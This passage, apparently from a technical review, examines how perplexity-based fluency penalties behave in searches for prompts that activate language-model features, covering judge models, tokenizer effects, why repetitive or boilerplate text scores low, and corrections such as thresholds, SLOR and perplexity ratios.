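Dividing by the judge's own token count also favors prompts that the judge splits into more tokens. Suppose two prompts each have a total surprisal of 48 nats under the judge, which splits one into 12 tokens and the other into 16. Their averages are 4.0 and 3.0 nats, although the judge assigns them equal probability. A search could lower the average by choosing rare words that break into many tokens, since the later tokens are often easy to predict. Dividing every total by the studied model's token count, which stays constant during the search, would avoid this.

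Even bits per byte does not compare models with different tokenizers fairly. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested it on untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, each token takes 14.6 bits to encode. If tokens average four bytes, that is 3.6 bits per byte, compared with 8 for an untrained model that reads single bytes. The first model does better because its tokenizer learned which letter sequences are common. On English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of around 24,000, but the best size was very different for some other languages.

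This doesn't invalidate the comparison between models A and B. Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that bits per byte correctly measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text. But a judge that encodes text more compactly isn't necessarily a better judge of language. They examined 85 versions of a 24-layer network, each trained by other researchers with a different tokenizer, and compared each version's bits per byte with its score on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical counterpart. The correlation was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.31. All these models had the same number of layers and saw the same documents, so the link could be stronger among judges that differ more.

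Converting units also cannot make probability a measure of grammaticality. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, studied 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly when the strings were unrelated. But within pairs that differed very little in meaning, differences in model scores correlated with differences in human judgments. A judge is therefore more reliable when it compares close variants of one prompt than when it applies a fixed cut-off to unrelated prompts. A researcher who still wants a cut-off has to measure it again for each new judge.

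### Should the judge be larger or smaller?

A model that predicts text better does not always predict human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories word by word, and eye movements from ten people who read newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisals improved a statistical prediction of the time spent on each word. In every family, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and each larger model improved it less.

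The larger models were particularly poor at predicting reading times for names. They assigned names low surprisal, so they predicted shorter reading times than people needed. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the amount of text that large models memorize in training.

Later studies confirm the pattern and partly explain it. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the pattern is not caused by models having already seen the test passages. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that for most models, the fit between surprisal and human reading times peaks after about two billion tokens of training and then declines; by comparison, Pythia-12B was trained on 300 billion tokens.

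Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about neighboring words. They counted word sequences in six large text collections and compared the resulting surprisals with the eye movements of 470 readers. The frequency of single words and of word pairs correlated best with reading time, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. They also followed three families of language models through training and found that the more closely a model's surprisals matched those from short word sequences, the better they matched reading times.

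This is weak evidence for using a small judge, because reading time is a poor substitute for a judgment of fluency. The eye usually moves on from a word within a quarter of a second, which Michaelov and Levy argue is too soon for the reader to have fully worked out the context. The passages in these studies were also well written, so the results don't show which model best separates readable prompts from garbled ones.

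In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) extracted next-word predictions from the inner layers of 21 models by applying the output step early. Inner layers of the larger models matched human data at least as well as the smaller models did. The best layer depended on the task. For self-paced reading of the ten stories, the improvement in fit fell from 23.6 for the first fifth of the layers to 7.1 for the last fifth. For the Maze task on the same stories, in which people choose which of two words plausibly continues the sentence, it rose from 1.6 to 31.8.

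Deciding whether a prompt reads naturally seems closer to the Maze task than to reading quickly, so the reading-time results are a weak argument against large judges, whose ordinary scores come from the final layer. The problem with names is more relevant, because a prompt built from obscure names and partly memorized web text could score well under a large judge and still puzzle a reader.

A researcher could also adapt the inner-layer method to score fluency from the studied model's predictions at a layer before the feature. Nobody seems to have tried this in prompt search. The score would exclude the feature's own effect and need no second model, but early layers usually predict text less accurately than later ones.

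### Should the judge be a base model or a chat model?

The evidence favors a base model for judging plain text. Chat tuning raised cross-entropy on ordinary text in all the models that Kissane and colleagues tested. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models often predicted human reading behavior worse than base models. Even with prompting, the tuned models did worse than smaller base models.

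A separate base model also makes it easy to leave the chat formatting out of the fluency score, because it requires its own forward pass. A base model from another family would be more independent than the studied model's own base version, which may share the feature.

### Word counts as a judge

Word counts can also serve as the judge, without a neural network. Infini-gram is a search index that counts how often any sequence of words occurs in collections of up to trillions of tokens. Michaelov and Levy turned its counts into scores with a rule called Stupid Backoff. The rule scores a word that follows four others by dividing the count of the five-word sequence by the count of the first four words. If the five-word sequence never occurs, the rule drops the earliest word, applies the same calculation to the remaining four, and multiplies the result by a fixed factor, normally 0.4.

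The prompt "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" can show how the score works, using invented counts. In this example, "ie" occurs 400,000 times in a collection, "example" follows it 20 times, and no sequence of three or more words from the prompt occurs. To score "example", the rule backs off three times, from five words to two, which gives 0.4³ × 20 / 400,000, or 0.0000032. That is a surprisal of 12.7 nats, which adds about 1.05 nats to the average of a 12-token prompt. With these counts, the judge would flag the word where a reader stumbles, even though Pythia-12B scored the whole prompt as ordinary.

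An n-gram model such as infini-gram shares no features with the studied model, and the researcher can trace every score to the counts behind it. It is especially useful for checking whether a prompt resembles the training data. Infini-gram covers the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, so a researcher could compare Pythia's probability for a phrase with how often the phrase occurs there. This could expose phrases whose probability Pythia overestimates.

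Simple counts can also agree reasonably well with people. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) predicted people's ratings of sentences from the frequency of four- or five-word sequences, the number of misspellings and the frequency of single words. Its predictions correlated more strongly with the average rating than individual non-experts' ratings did (0.44 to 0.49).

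Counts cover only short runs of words, so a search could join common five-word phrases into a prompt that scores well but makes no sense as a whole. The scores also aren't true probabilities, because they don't add up to one. They provide no gradient, so a count-based judge can select or rank prompts but can't shortlist tokens through EPO's gradient.

### Several judges at once

Using several judges makes it harder for a search to exploit any one judge's errors. Shabalin and colleagues mention that related red-teaming work used several models for the fluency penalty.

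A second judge could help with the first-token problem in Gemma. In the earlier calculation, opening a 20-token prompt with a fragment such as "secon" instead of a normal word lowered the prompt's cross-entropy by 0.23 nats. If a second judge gives the normal word a probability of 0.001 and the fragment a probability of 0.000001, the fragment raises the cross-entropy under that judge by 0.35 nats. The average over both judges then rises by 0.06 nats, so the search would no longer favor the fragment for fluency.

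Simple averaging works only if the judges' scores are on similar scales. *Ask a Local* (2025), a method for detecting false statements in model answers, rescales each model's perplexities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make them comparable, using the words of the question as the baseline. It excludes up to the first five tokens from that baseline because perplexity is often unusually high there. For optimized prompts, ordinary text of the same length would be a better baseline, since it includes those early positions.

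Researchers also have to decide how to combine the rescaled scores. Suppose a prompt is one standard deviation below the mean under one judge and three above it under another. Its average is only one above the mean, which may be acceptable, but using the worse score would probably reject it. Using the worse score protects better against one judge being too lenient, but it also rejects good prompts whenever a single judge is too harsh, for example because its training data contained little computer code.

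Neither rule helps when all the judges make the same mistake. Neural models that learned from similar web text may all rate the same scraps of web pages as fluent. Pairing a neural model with counts of short phrases would make the errors more varied, because the neural model can use the whole prompt as context and the counts can show whether each phrase occurs in real text.

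## Why does repetitive and formulaic text get low perplexity?

When two prompts activate a feature equally, a fluency penalty always favors the more predictable one. Ordinary writing is only moderately predictable, so a search that keeps lowering the cross-entropy can end up with text that repeats itself or follows a familiar template. Such text gets low perplexity partly because perplexity measures predictability, and partly because most language models can copy earlier text.

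### The most probable text is not typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a cross-entropy of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per toss. A real run has about ten tails, and each tail has a surprisal of 2.303 nats, so real runs average

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats per toss

If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped 100 times, the sequence with the lowest perplexity is all heads, even though anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. It is 3.5 billion times as probable as any one sequence with exactly ten tails. But there are 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, and together they account for 13% of runs, while all heads comes up about once in 38,000 runs.

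The low perplexity of repetitive and formulaic text isn't a problem when researchers use perplexity to compare models, because the text stays fixed and the models vary. For example, on real tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 averages 0.325 nats, and any other probability does worse (0.99 averages 0.47). A prompt search keeps the model fixed and varies the text, so the score can fall well below the level of real text. Franca and Tong (2026) prove the general result in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that no way of generating text has a lower expected cross-entropy than always outputting the scoring model's single most probable sequence, and that even sampling from the model's own probabilities does worse.

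In a prompt search, the activation term usually works against this extreme.

### The likelihood trap

Researchers saw this problem in text generation before anyone optimized prompts for features. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes passages that GPT-2 Large continued by beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation by extending several candidates at once. Given a news item about unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote a few plausible words and then repeated the Spanish name of a Mexican university over and over. The paper also reports that the vast majority of phrases tested, including random ones, became more probable each time they were repeated.

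Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap. For a continuation of 30 tokens, the length they used in their main experiments, the turning point is 1.9 nats per token. Two of their examples that mostly copied earlier text have about 0.5 and 0.8 nats per token, and two reasonable ones have about 2.5 and 2.9.

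Less than 0.5% of the text GPT-2 produced by ordinary sampling was beyond the turning point. Someone who only samples from the model will therefore rarely see the trap, but a search that minimizes cross-entropy moves directly toward it. The 1.9-nat figure doesn't apply to optimized prompts, because it comes from continuations that followed about 20 words of context.

The trap also depends on the kind of text. *Next-Concept Modeling* (2026) reports results for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. *Next-Concept Modeling* used GPT-2 Large as the judge for two kinds of text:

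| Text | Perplexity, real | Perplexity, greedy | Variety, real | Variety, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 1,024 tokens | 14.15 | 1.07 | 230 | 5 |
| Simple short stories, 128 tokens | 9.67 | 5.34 | 52 | 58 |

The variety columns show the paper's entropy figures converted to the number of equally frequent tokens that would give the same entropy. The greedy web pages had almost no variety. The greedy stories were also more predictable than real ones but used just as many different words, so low perplexity alone doesn't prove that a text is repetitive.

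### How transformers copy

Repeated text is predictable because transformers can copy from earlier in the prompt using attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token's activations some information about the token before it. The second, called an induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and raises that token's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads make "sat" more probable.

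The circuit works whatever the tokens are. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. A string of gibberish can therefore be highly probable when it repeats, even if it was very improbable the first time.

They found that induction heads form early in training in language models of every size with more than one layer. They showed that removing these heads from small models greatly reduces the ability to learn from context, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than it had with the heads intact,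 but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

Induction heads may not be the whole explanation. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences from the Pile and always took the most probable next token. In 82% of cases the model fell into a loop. They then put two copies of each looping phrase in a new prompt and had the model continue it. The probability of the next token rose with each cycle in both settings. In the loops that arose on their own, this probability was high from the beginning, and many heads each contributed a little. When the prompt supplied the phrase, the probability started low and climbed steeply.

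An odd phrase in an optimized prompt is closer to the second setting. Its first repeat may still be fairly surprising, but later repeats may be much less so.

### What repetition does to the average

Suppose an odd phrase of four tokens costs 6 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 400. A 12-token prompt can contain it three times. If each repeated token costs 0.5 nats, the cross-entropy of the prompt is

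(4 × 6 + 8 × 0.5) / 12 = 2.33 nats

That is a perplexity of 10, compared with 3.7 nats and a perplexity of 40 for the average 12-token slice of the Pile. At λ = 1, the difference is worth 1.4 units of activation. Shorter phrases fit into the prompt more often and score even lower:

| Contents of a 12-token prompt | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase, once | 6.00 | 403 |
| 6-token phrase, twice | 3.25 | 26 |
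| 4-token phrase, three times | 2.33 | 10 |
| 2-token phrase, six times | 1.42 | 4.1 |
| One token, 12 times | 0.96 | 2.6 |

The figure of 0.5 nats is an assumption, though it is close to the averages for the copied examples from Zhang and colleagues. The conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because the phrase said three times has a lower average loss than the Pile as long as the loss on each repeated token is below 2.55 nats, which means a probability above about 8%.

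The phrase could also be far stranger. If the repeats have a loss of 0.5 nats per token, the first occurrence could have a loss of 10.1 and the prompt would still match the Pile average. A model that treated all of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely would have a loss of 10.8 nats on each. Three copies of a nearly random string of tokens could therefore have about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

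A search that changes one token at a time can build a repetitive prompt gradually. Once the prompt contains "A B" and a second "A", putting "B" after the second "A" immediately lowers the cross-entropy. Methods that take candidate tokens from a model's own predictions make this step more likely, because the model predicts the second "B".

### Measurements on repeated and incoherent text

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how repetition affects the perplexity of good text. They repeated the last few tokens of each of 2,786 passages from well-rated Wikipedia articles and computed the perplexity with GPT-2 Large.

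| Text added at the end | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, 3 times | 88 | 25% |
| Last 5 tokens, once | 50 | 39% |
| Last 5 tokens, 3 times | 22 | 0.9% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

The averages exaggerate the effect because a few passages with very high perplexities dominate them, so the last column is more reliable. Doubling a single token raised the perplexity of most passages, so the score can detect a small error, but repeating ten tokens even once lowered the perplexity of nearly all of them.

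Part of the fall in perplexity is due to length, because the twelve copies of ten tokens more than doubled the average passage length, and longer passages had lower perplexity anyway. In a search with a fixed prompt length, a repeat has to replace other tokens, as in the 12-token calculation.

Wang and colleagues also found that average perplexity rose from 169 to 280 when they removed the final punctuation mark and to 690 when they removed all punctuation. The change was largest for short sentences. These averages also depend on extreme cases, but a calculation shows why one mark can matter. Suppose a 12-token text averages 3.7 nats per token and ends in a full stop that contributes 0.7 nats. Removing the full stop raises the average to 4.0 nats and the perplexity from 40 to 53, though few readers would think the text much less fluent. Any easily predicted token lowers the average in this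 way, whether or not it improves the text.

Franca and Tong built four simple generators that produce incoherent text by design. The generators use only counts of tokens and phrases from a text collection, with no training and no access to the judge, GPT-2 Large. Franca and Tong compared them with 12 trained models, including 11 diffusion models, which produce a text by refining all of it in steps. They used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of 1,024-token samples from each. Real web text had a perplexity of 17.1.

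| Generator | What it outputs | Perplexity | Trained models with higher perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | The 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over | 19.6 | 11 of 12 |
| Mirror | 512 random tokens from the 5,000 most common, then the same 512 again | 40.8 | 7 of 12 |
| Phrase bank | Random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common | 60.7 | 5 of 12 |
| Top-k | Random tokens from the 64 most common | 99.9 | 2 of 12 |

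Mirror shows the effect of copying most clearly. If its second half had zero cross-entropy, the first half must have averaged 7.4 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1,700. Adding a perfectly predicted copy halves the average cross-entropy, which reduces the perplexity to its square root, about 41. Periodic goes through its list about two and a half times. When Franca and Tong tried other list lengths, they measured perplexities as low as 4.7, far below that of real text, with about as much token variety as the trained models' output.

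The other two generators, which don't copy whole passages, did worse. Top-k beat only the two weakest trained models, so common words alone are not enough to reach the level of real text. Phrase bank did better because each five-token phrase is real text, even though the phrases don't fit together.

These samples are much longer than an optimized prompt, which gives repetition more opportunity to lower perplexity. But the effect was also strong at 128 tokens. On a second text collection, a version of Periodic with 64 tokens in its list had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text.

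### Boilerplate and templates

Memorized text also gets low perplexity because, as with repetition, the first few tokens make the rest easy to predict. A model trained on thousands of copies of a software license can predict most of it from the opening words. If the first four tokens of a 12-token prompt have a loss of 5 nats each and the next eight have a probability of 0.9 each, the average loss is 1.74 nats per token, a perplexity of 5.7.

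Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, checked how much highly predictable text comes directly from the training data. They had Pythia-6.9B continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on four scientific topics, 800 times in all. They took every run of six tokens in the output in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9, and searched for it in the model's training data, the Pile. Of 4,701 runs, 41% had an exact match, and 21% repeated part of the prompt.

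The most common matches were stock phrases and standard text such as legal disclaimers, license terms and web-page code. Runs that occurred more than 50 times in the Pile made up 50% of the total for texts about drugs but only 8% for texts about nuclear physics. Overall, 59% of runs had no match, although the search index used a different tokenizer from Pythia and may have missed some. Much highly predictable text is therefore not a verbatim copy of the training data. It can instead follow a familiar pattern with new words, or repeat something from earlier in the context.

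A low score is more defensible for boilerplate than for repetition. People wrote the license, the training data contains it many times, and a reader can understand it. The drawback for feature research is that some words may be in the prompt only because they are easy to predict, as with EPO's web-page scraps.

### A proof about confident models

Averaging can also hide mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer predicts some long sequence confidently and correctly, it must also give very low perplexity to another sequence that it predicts wrongly. The model's task is to read a string of zeros and ones and reproduce it. The proof assumes that the model always outputs the most probable bit, that it can confidently copy one particular string at any length, and that its encoding of token positions meets a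 technical condition satisfied by most common encodings.

The argument starts from the string that the model copies well and flips one bit. In a long enough string, one changed bit hardly affects the model's predictions, so the model reproduces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The error adds a limited amount to the total surprisal, and dividing by the length makes it disappear. For example, suppose the model gives 0.99 to the bit it expects and 0.01 to the other:

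| Length of the string | Cross-entropy, no errors | Cross-entropy, one error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.010 | 0.393 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend in Gemma 3 4B. They asked it to copy a string of zeros, and then the same string with a one at the end. As the strings got longer, their scores moved closer together, while the model got worse at copying the second string. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn.

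The theorem has limited relevance to optimized prompts. It concerns whether a prediction is correct, not whether text is natural, and it applies only to sufficiently long inputs. In a string of 12 tokens, a single error is still easy to see. The theorem would matter more for a search over prompts of hundreds of tokens, where one badly placed word could have almost no effect on the fluency score.

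### Repetition in feature search

The fluency penalty isn't always the cause of repetition in optimized prompts. Shabalin and colleagues studied a Gemma latent that responds to the word "quite". Some of the prompts that activated it most strongly were hard to read and contained little but "quite" repeated many times. They displayed the prompts with the lowest perplexity instead, because those were more readable.

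The repetition was worst at the high-activation end, which suggests that repeating the word raised the activation. If the penalty had been the main cause, the repetition should have been worst at the low-perplexity end. The penalty probably did little to discourage repetition, since by the earlier calculation a single token repeated 12 times could score below 1 nat.

Cardoso and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the search method causes repetition. A latent responds only to the token "foo", and the search can only add tokens at the end of the prompt. Because the search measures activation at the last position, every new token has to be "foo", and the result is "foo foo foo" even without a fluency penalty. A transformer-based fluency penalty would not prevent this, because each additional "foo" is easier to predict than the last. ADAPT avoids the repetition by also inserting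 tokens in the middle of the prompt, which lets the search improve the words before "foo".

Repetitive prompts can accurately show what some features respond to. One Gemma latent responds to repeated tokens, and this pattern was obvious even in the low-perplexity prompts. Another latent responds to prepositions in contexts like those where prepositions appeared earlier. A judge that rejected all repetition would reject the prompts that show what these latents do.

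Running the same search with and without the penalty would show how much of the repetition comes from the judge. No one seems to have published counts of repeated tokens from a prompt search at different values of λ.

### Does a different judge help?

A second transformer is unlikely to solve the problem, because it can copy too, and a larger one may copy more reliably. Franca and Tong's generators had no access to GPT-2 Large, and nobody had tuned their output to its errors, yet GPT-2 Large still gave that output low perplexity. Using a reference model's perplexity can stop a feature from lowering its own penalty, but repeated text keeps its advantage.

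People are much worse than language models at this kind of copying. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, two to four times in a row, and occasionally asked them for the next word. GPT-2 Small did the same task. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while the model was almost perfect after one presentation.

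Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to heads that behave like induction heads, and found that weakening the model's long-distance attention made its predictions more like people's. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) also says that language models' predictions are moving away from people's partly because the models have near-perfect memory of earlier words. A judge with a more human memory would give repetition less of an advantage. But it would still measure predictability, and readers can find "quite quite quite" unnatural even when they know exactly which word comes next.

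Asking a language model to judge a text avoids this difficulty. Franca and Tong had four language models compare pairs of samples and say which was better. Three of them ranked all four simple generators below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often rated both samples poor and so hardly separated them. Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked Periodic last, although Periodic had the second-best perplexity. Nemotron's ratings of the 12 trained models also agreed fairly well with those of nine people (a rank correlation of 0.67), but the people didn't rate the simple generators.

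Using a different model as the judge can help more with memorized text, if that model was trained on different data. Depending on the topic, between 7.5% and 11% of the predictable runs of text that Wuhrmann and colleagues found occurred only one to four times in the Pile. Such passages would probably have higher perplexity under a model that wasn't trained on those documents. Common licenses and disclaimers would still have low perplexity, because they are all over the web.

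Word counts from a fixed text collection have the opposite strengths. They don't change in response to the prompt, so a phrase that scores 6 nats per token the first time scores about the same the third time, and repeating it doesn't lower the perplexity. But they make boilerplate look extremely fluent, because its word sequences are so common.

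## Which corrections stop a judge from rewarding repetition?

Repetition keeps its advantage when one language model replaces another as judge, so the alternative is to change how the search uses the score. A researcher can set limits on cross-entropy, stop rewarding further reductions once it falls below a threshold, subtract word frequency, compare two scores, or count repeats. The limits and the threshold come from work on optimized prompts. The other corrections come from text generation and from research on what models memorize, so their results only partly apply to 12-token prompts.

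### A permitted range

Graham and colleagues keep only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats (a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100) and report the most activating of these. They explain that very low values often come from repeating the same word, and that outputs with very high values are clearly not fluent. They chose the limits to match human-written text.

The table shows how many outputs passed for the 102 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. The infilling version of EPO periodically freezes the most activating tokens and some random ones, and a diffusion language model rewrites the rest. GPT-4o on its own wrote prompts from a description of each latent and the passages that activated it most.

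| Source of the text | Outputs | Between 3 and 9 nats | Share | Latents with an output left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 838 | 754 | 90% | 101 |
| EPO with GPT-4o rewriting | 948 | 811 | 86% | 101 |
| EPO with infilling | 968 | 831 | 86% | 101 |
| GCG | 306 | 124 | 41% | 80 |
| GPT-4o alone | 612 | 261 | 43% | 75 |
| Most activating dataset passages | 1,011 | 803 | 79% | 99 |

The limits of 3 and 9 nats excluded more than half of GPT-4o's outputs, almost as large a share as GCG's. These counts don't show how many outputs fell below 3 nats and how many were above 9. The lower limit is the more likely cause, because GPT-4o was told to write fluent, complete sentences. A fifth of the dataset passages also failed, although they are real text. At this benchmark's prompt length of 36 tokens, a lower limit of 3 nats may exclude much normal writing.

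The same limits worked very differently in the benchmark's story task, where each method rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word the model predicts later. GPT-4o's sentences passed 95% of the time (2,639 of 2,765), and all 67 sentences written by people passed, compared with 40% of EPO's and none of GCG's.

The filter also affects comparisons between methods. Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the highest one found in dataset passages. On that scale, the filter lowered GPT-4o's mean from 0.68 to 0.45 and its maximum from 31.6 to 2. EPO's mean fell only from 3.33 to 3.11. EPO's mean was therefore about five times GPT-4o's before filtering and about seven times after.

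The lower limit catches a plausible phrase said three times but misses a garbled one. In the earlier example of a four-token phrase said three times, with repeats at 0.5 nats per token, the average reaches 3 nats, enough to pass, if the tokens of the first copy average 8 nats. The upper limit is also loose enough that the "Longlowball" prompt for Pythia's "example" neuron, at 7.68 nats, would pass easily.

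Looking at each token's surprisal would expose the garbled phrase, since every value is either 8 nats or 0.5 and none is close to the average. But ordinary text also mixes surprising and predictable tokens, so a researcher would have to measure how much variation is normal.

### A threshold below which the penalty stops

ADAPT removes the reward for making a prompt more predictable than it needs to be. At iteration k, Cardoso and colleagues score a prompt as

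score(t) = f(t) − λₖ · max(0, CE(t) − τ)

where τ (tau) is the threshold. A prompt at or below τ has no penalty. Above τ, the penalty grows with the excess. The multiplier follows an S-shaped curve over the course of the search:

λₖ = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s·(k − k_mid)))

Here k_mid is the iteration at which the penalty rises fastest, and s sets how steep the rise is. Cardoso and colleagues ran 25 iterations with a λ_max of 3, but their table of settings gives no values for τ, s or k_mid. If s were 0.5 and k_mid were 12, for example, the multiplier would be 0.01 at the first iteration, 0.14 at the sixth, 1.5 at the twelfth and 2.9 at the eighteenth. A user can turn off the threshold by setting τ to 0, or the schedule by setting s to 0, which by the formula fixes the multiplier at half of λ_max.

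Three copies of the same phrase have an original cross-entropy of 2.33 nats, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary prompt. A plain penalty with λ = 3 therefore gives the repetitive prompt an advantage of 4.1 units of activation. A threshold of 4 nats removes this advantage because both prompts fall below it.

Repetition can still help a prompt get below the threshold. A 12-token string of odd text at 6 nats per token would incur a penalty of 6 units. If the search replaced the last eight tokens with two more copies of the first four, the penalty would disappear. The threshold thus stops repetition from beating natural text on fluency, but repetition remains an easy way to avoid the penalty for strange tokens.

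The penalty schedule doesn't help prevent repetition. Early in the search the penalty is close to zero, so repetition that raises activation can enter the prompt, and the later penalty does not select against it. At the end, ADAPT returns the most activating prompt in its final population, whatever its cross-entropy, so the penalty affects the result only by influencing which candidates survive each round. Cardoso and colleagues tested a constant penalty without a threshold, so they did not measure how much the threshold itself changes the output.

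### Subtracting word frequency

A sentence can have high cross-entropy because it contains a rare word, even if the word fits perfectly. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for this by comparing the probability of each token in context with its overall frequency:

SLOR(t) = (1/n) · [ln p_M(t) − ln p_u(t)]

In this formula, p_M(t) is the probability that the language model gives the text, and p_u(t) is the product of the frequencies of its tokens. SLOR is therefore the average surprisal of the tokens taken alone minus the cross-entropy, and higher scores are better.

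*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) illustrates SLOR's correction for word rarity with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but the second usually has higher cross-entropy. If "Tuvalu" is 5 nats less probable than "France" both in general and after "citizen of", the two sentences get the same SLOR.

They tested SLOR on 2,955 texts that four automatic systems had shortened. Three to five people had rated the fluency of each shortened text from 1 to 3. The language models were small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, trained on news text. The table gives the correlation with the human ratings.

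| Score | Model of whole words | Model of word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| SLOR | 0.454 | 0.437 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Perplexity | 0.325 | 0.344 |

Perplexity did worst even though it ranks texts exactly as cross-entropy does. This kind of correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which stretches the differences among the least predictable texts.

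SLOR improved on cross-entropy by 0.051 for whole words but by only 0.024 for word pieces. Kann and colleagues suggest that differences in frequency matter less for word pieces. Current language models use word pieces, so the smaller gain is the better guide for them. The frequencies must also be counted over the same tokens that the model assigns probabilities to, so *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) builds its frequency model with the language model's tokenizer.

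SLOR makes the repetition problem worse. Suppose a prompt consists of one phrase said m times, and the search replaces every token of the phrase with one that is a nat rarer. The first copy becomes about a nat more surprising per token. The later copies hardly change, because the model can copy them. The cross-entropy therefore rises by 1/m, while the frequency term rises by 1, and SLOR improves by

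1 − 1/m

Rarity doesn't change the SLOR score of a phrase that occurs once, as intended, but each nat of rarity adds 0.67 to the score of a phrase that occurs three times. Plain cross-entropy at least penalizes rare tokens a little, whereas the best way to score well under SLOR is to repeat the rarest tokens in the vocabulary. These include the word fragments that already caused problems in the Gemma searches.

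### Comparing two scores

Researchers who look for memorized training data have the same difficulty. They search for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability, but repetitive text can also get high probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens from GPT-2 XL and examined those with the lowest perplexity. Most of the samples that were not memorized contained repeated strings, such as "I love you" over and over. Other samples were predictable for trivial reasons, like the numbers from 1 to 100.

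Their solution was to divide the model's score by a second score for the same text. A competent second model also finds repetition and counting predictable, so the ratio stays close to its usual value. It becomes unusually low only when the first model finds the text much more predictable than the second does. With two language models A and B, the ratio is

CE_A(t) / CE_B(t)

A second ratio divided the text's perplexity by its size after compression with zlib. A third used only GPT-2 XL and compared the text's perplexity with that of the same text in lower case. The last ranking used the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch, which would be meaningless for a 12-token prompt.

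For each ranking, they inspected 100 of the top 1,000 samples and counted how many contained memorized text. They generated the samples in three ways: with no opening text, with no opening text but extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and with a few opening words from the web.

| Ranking | No opening text | Extra randomness | Opening words from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
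| Ratio to GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to zlib size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Ratio to lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |

The counts measure memorized text, so they show the removal of repetition only indirectly. But repeated strings made up most of the false positives when perplexity alone set the ranking, and the count probably would not have risen from 9 to 41 or 59 if those strings had stayed at the top.

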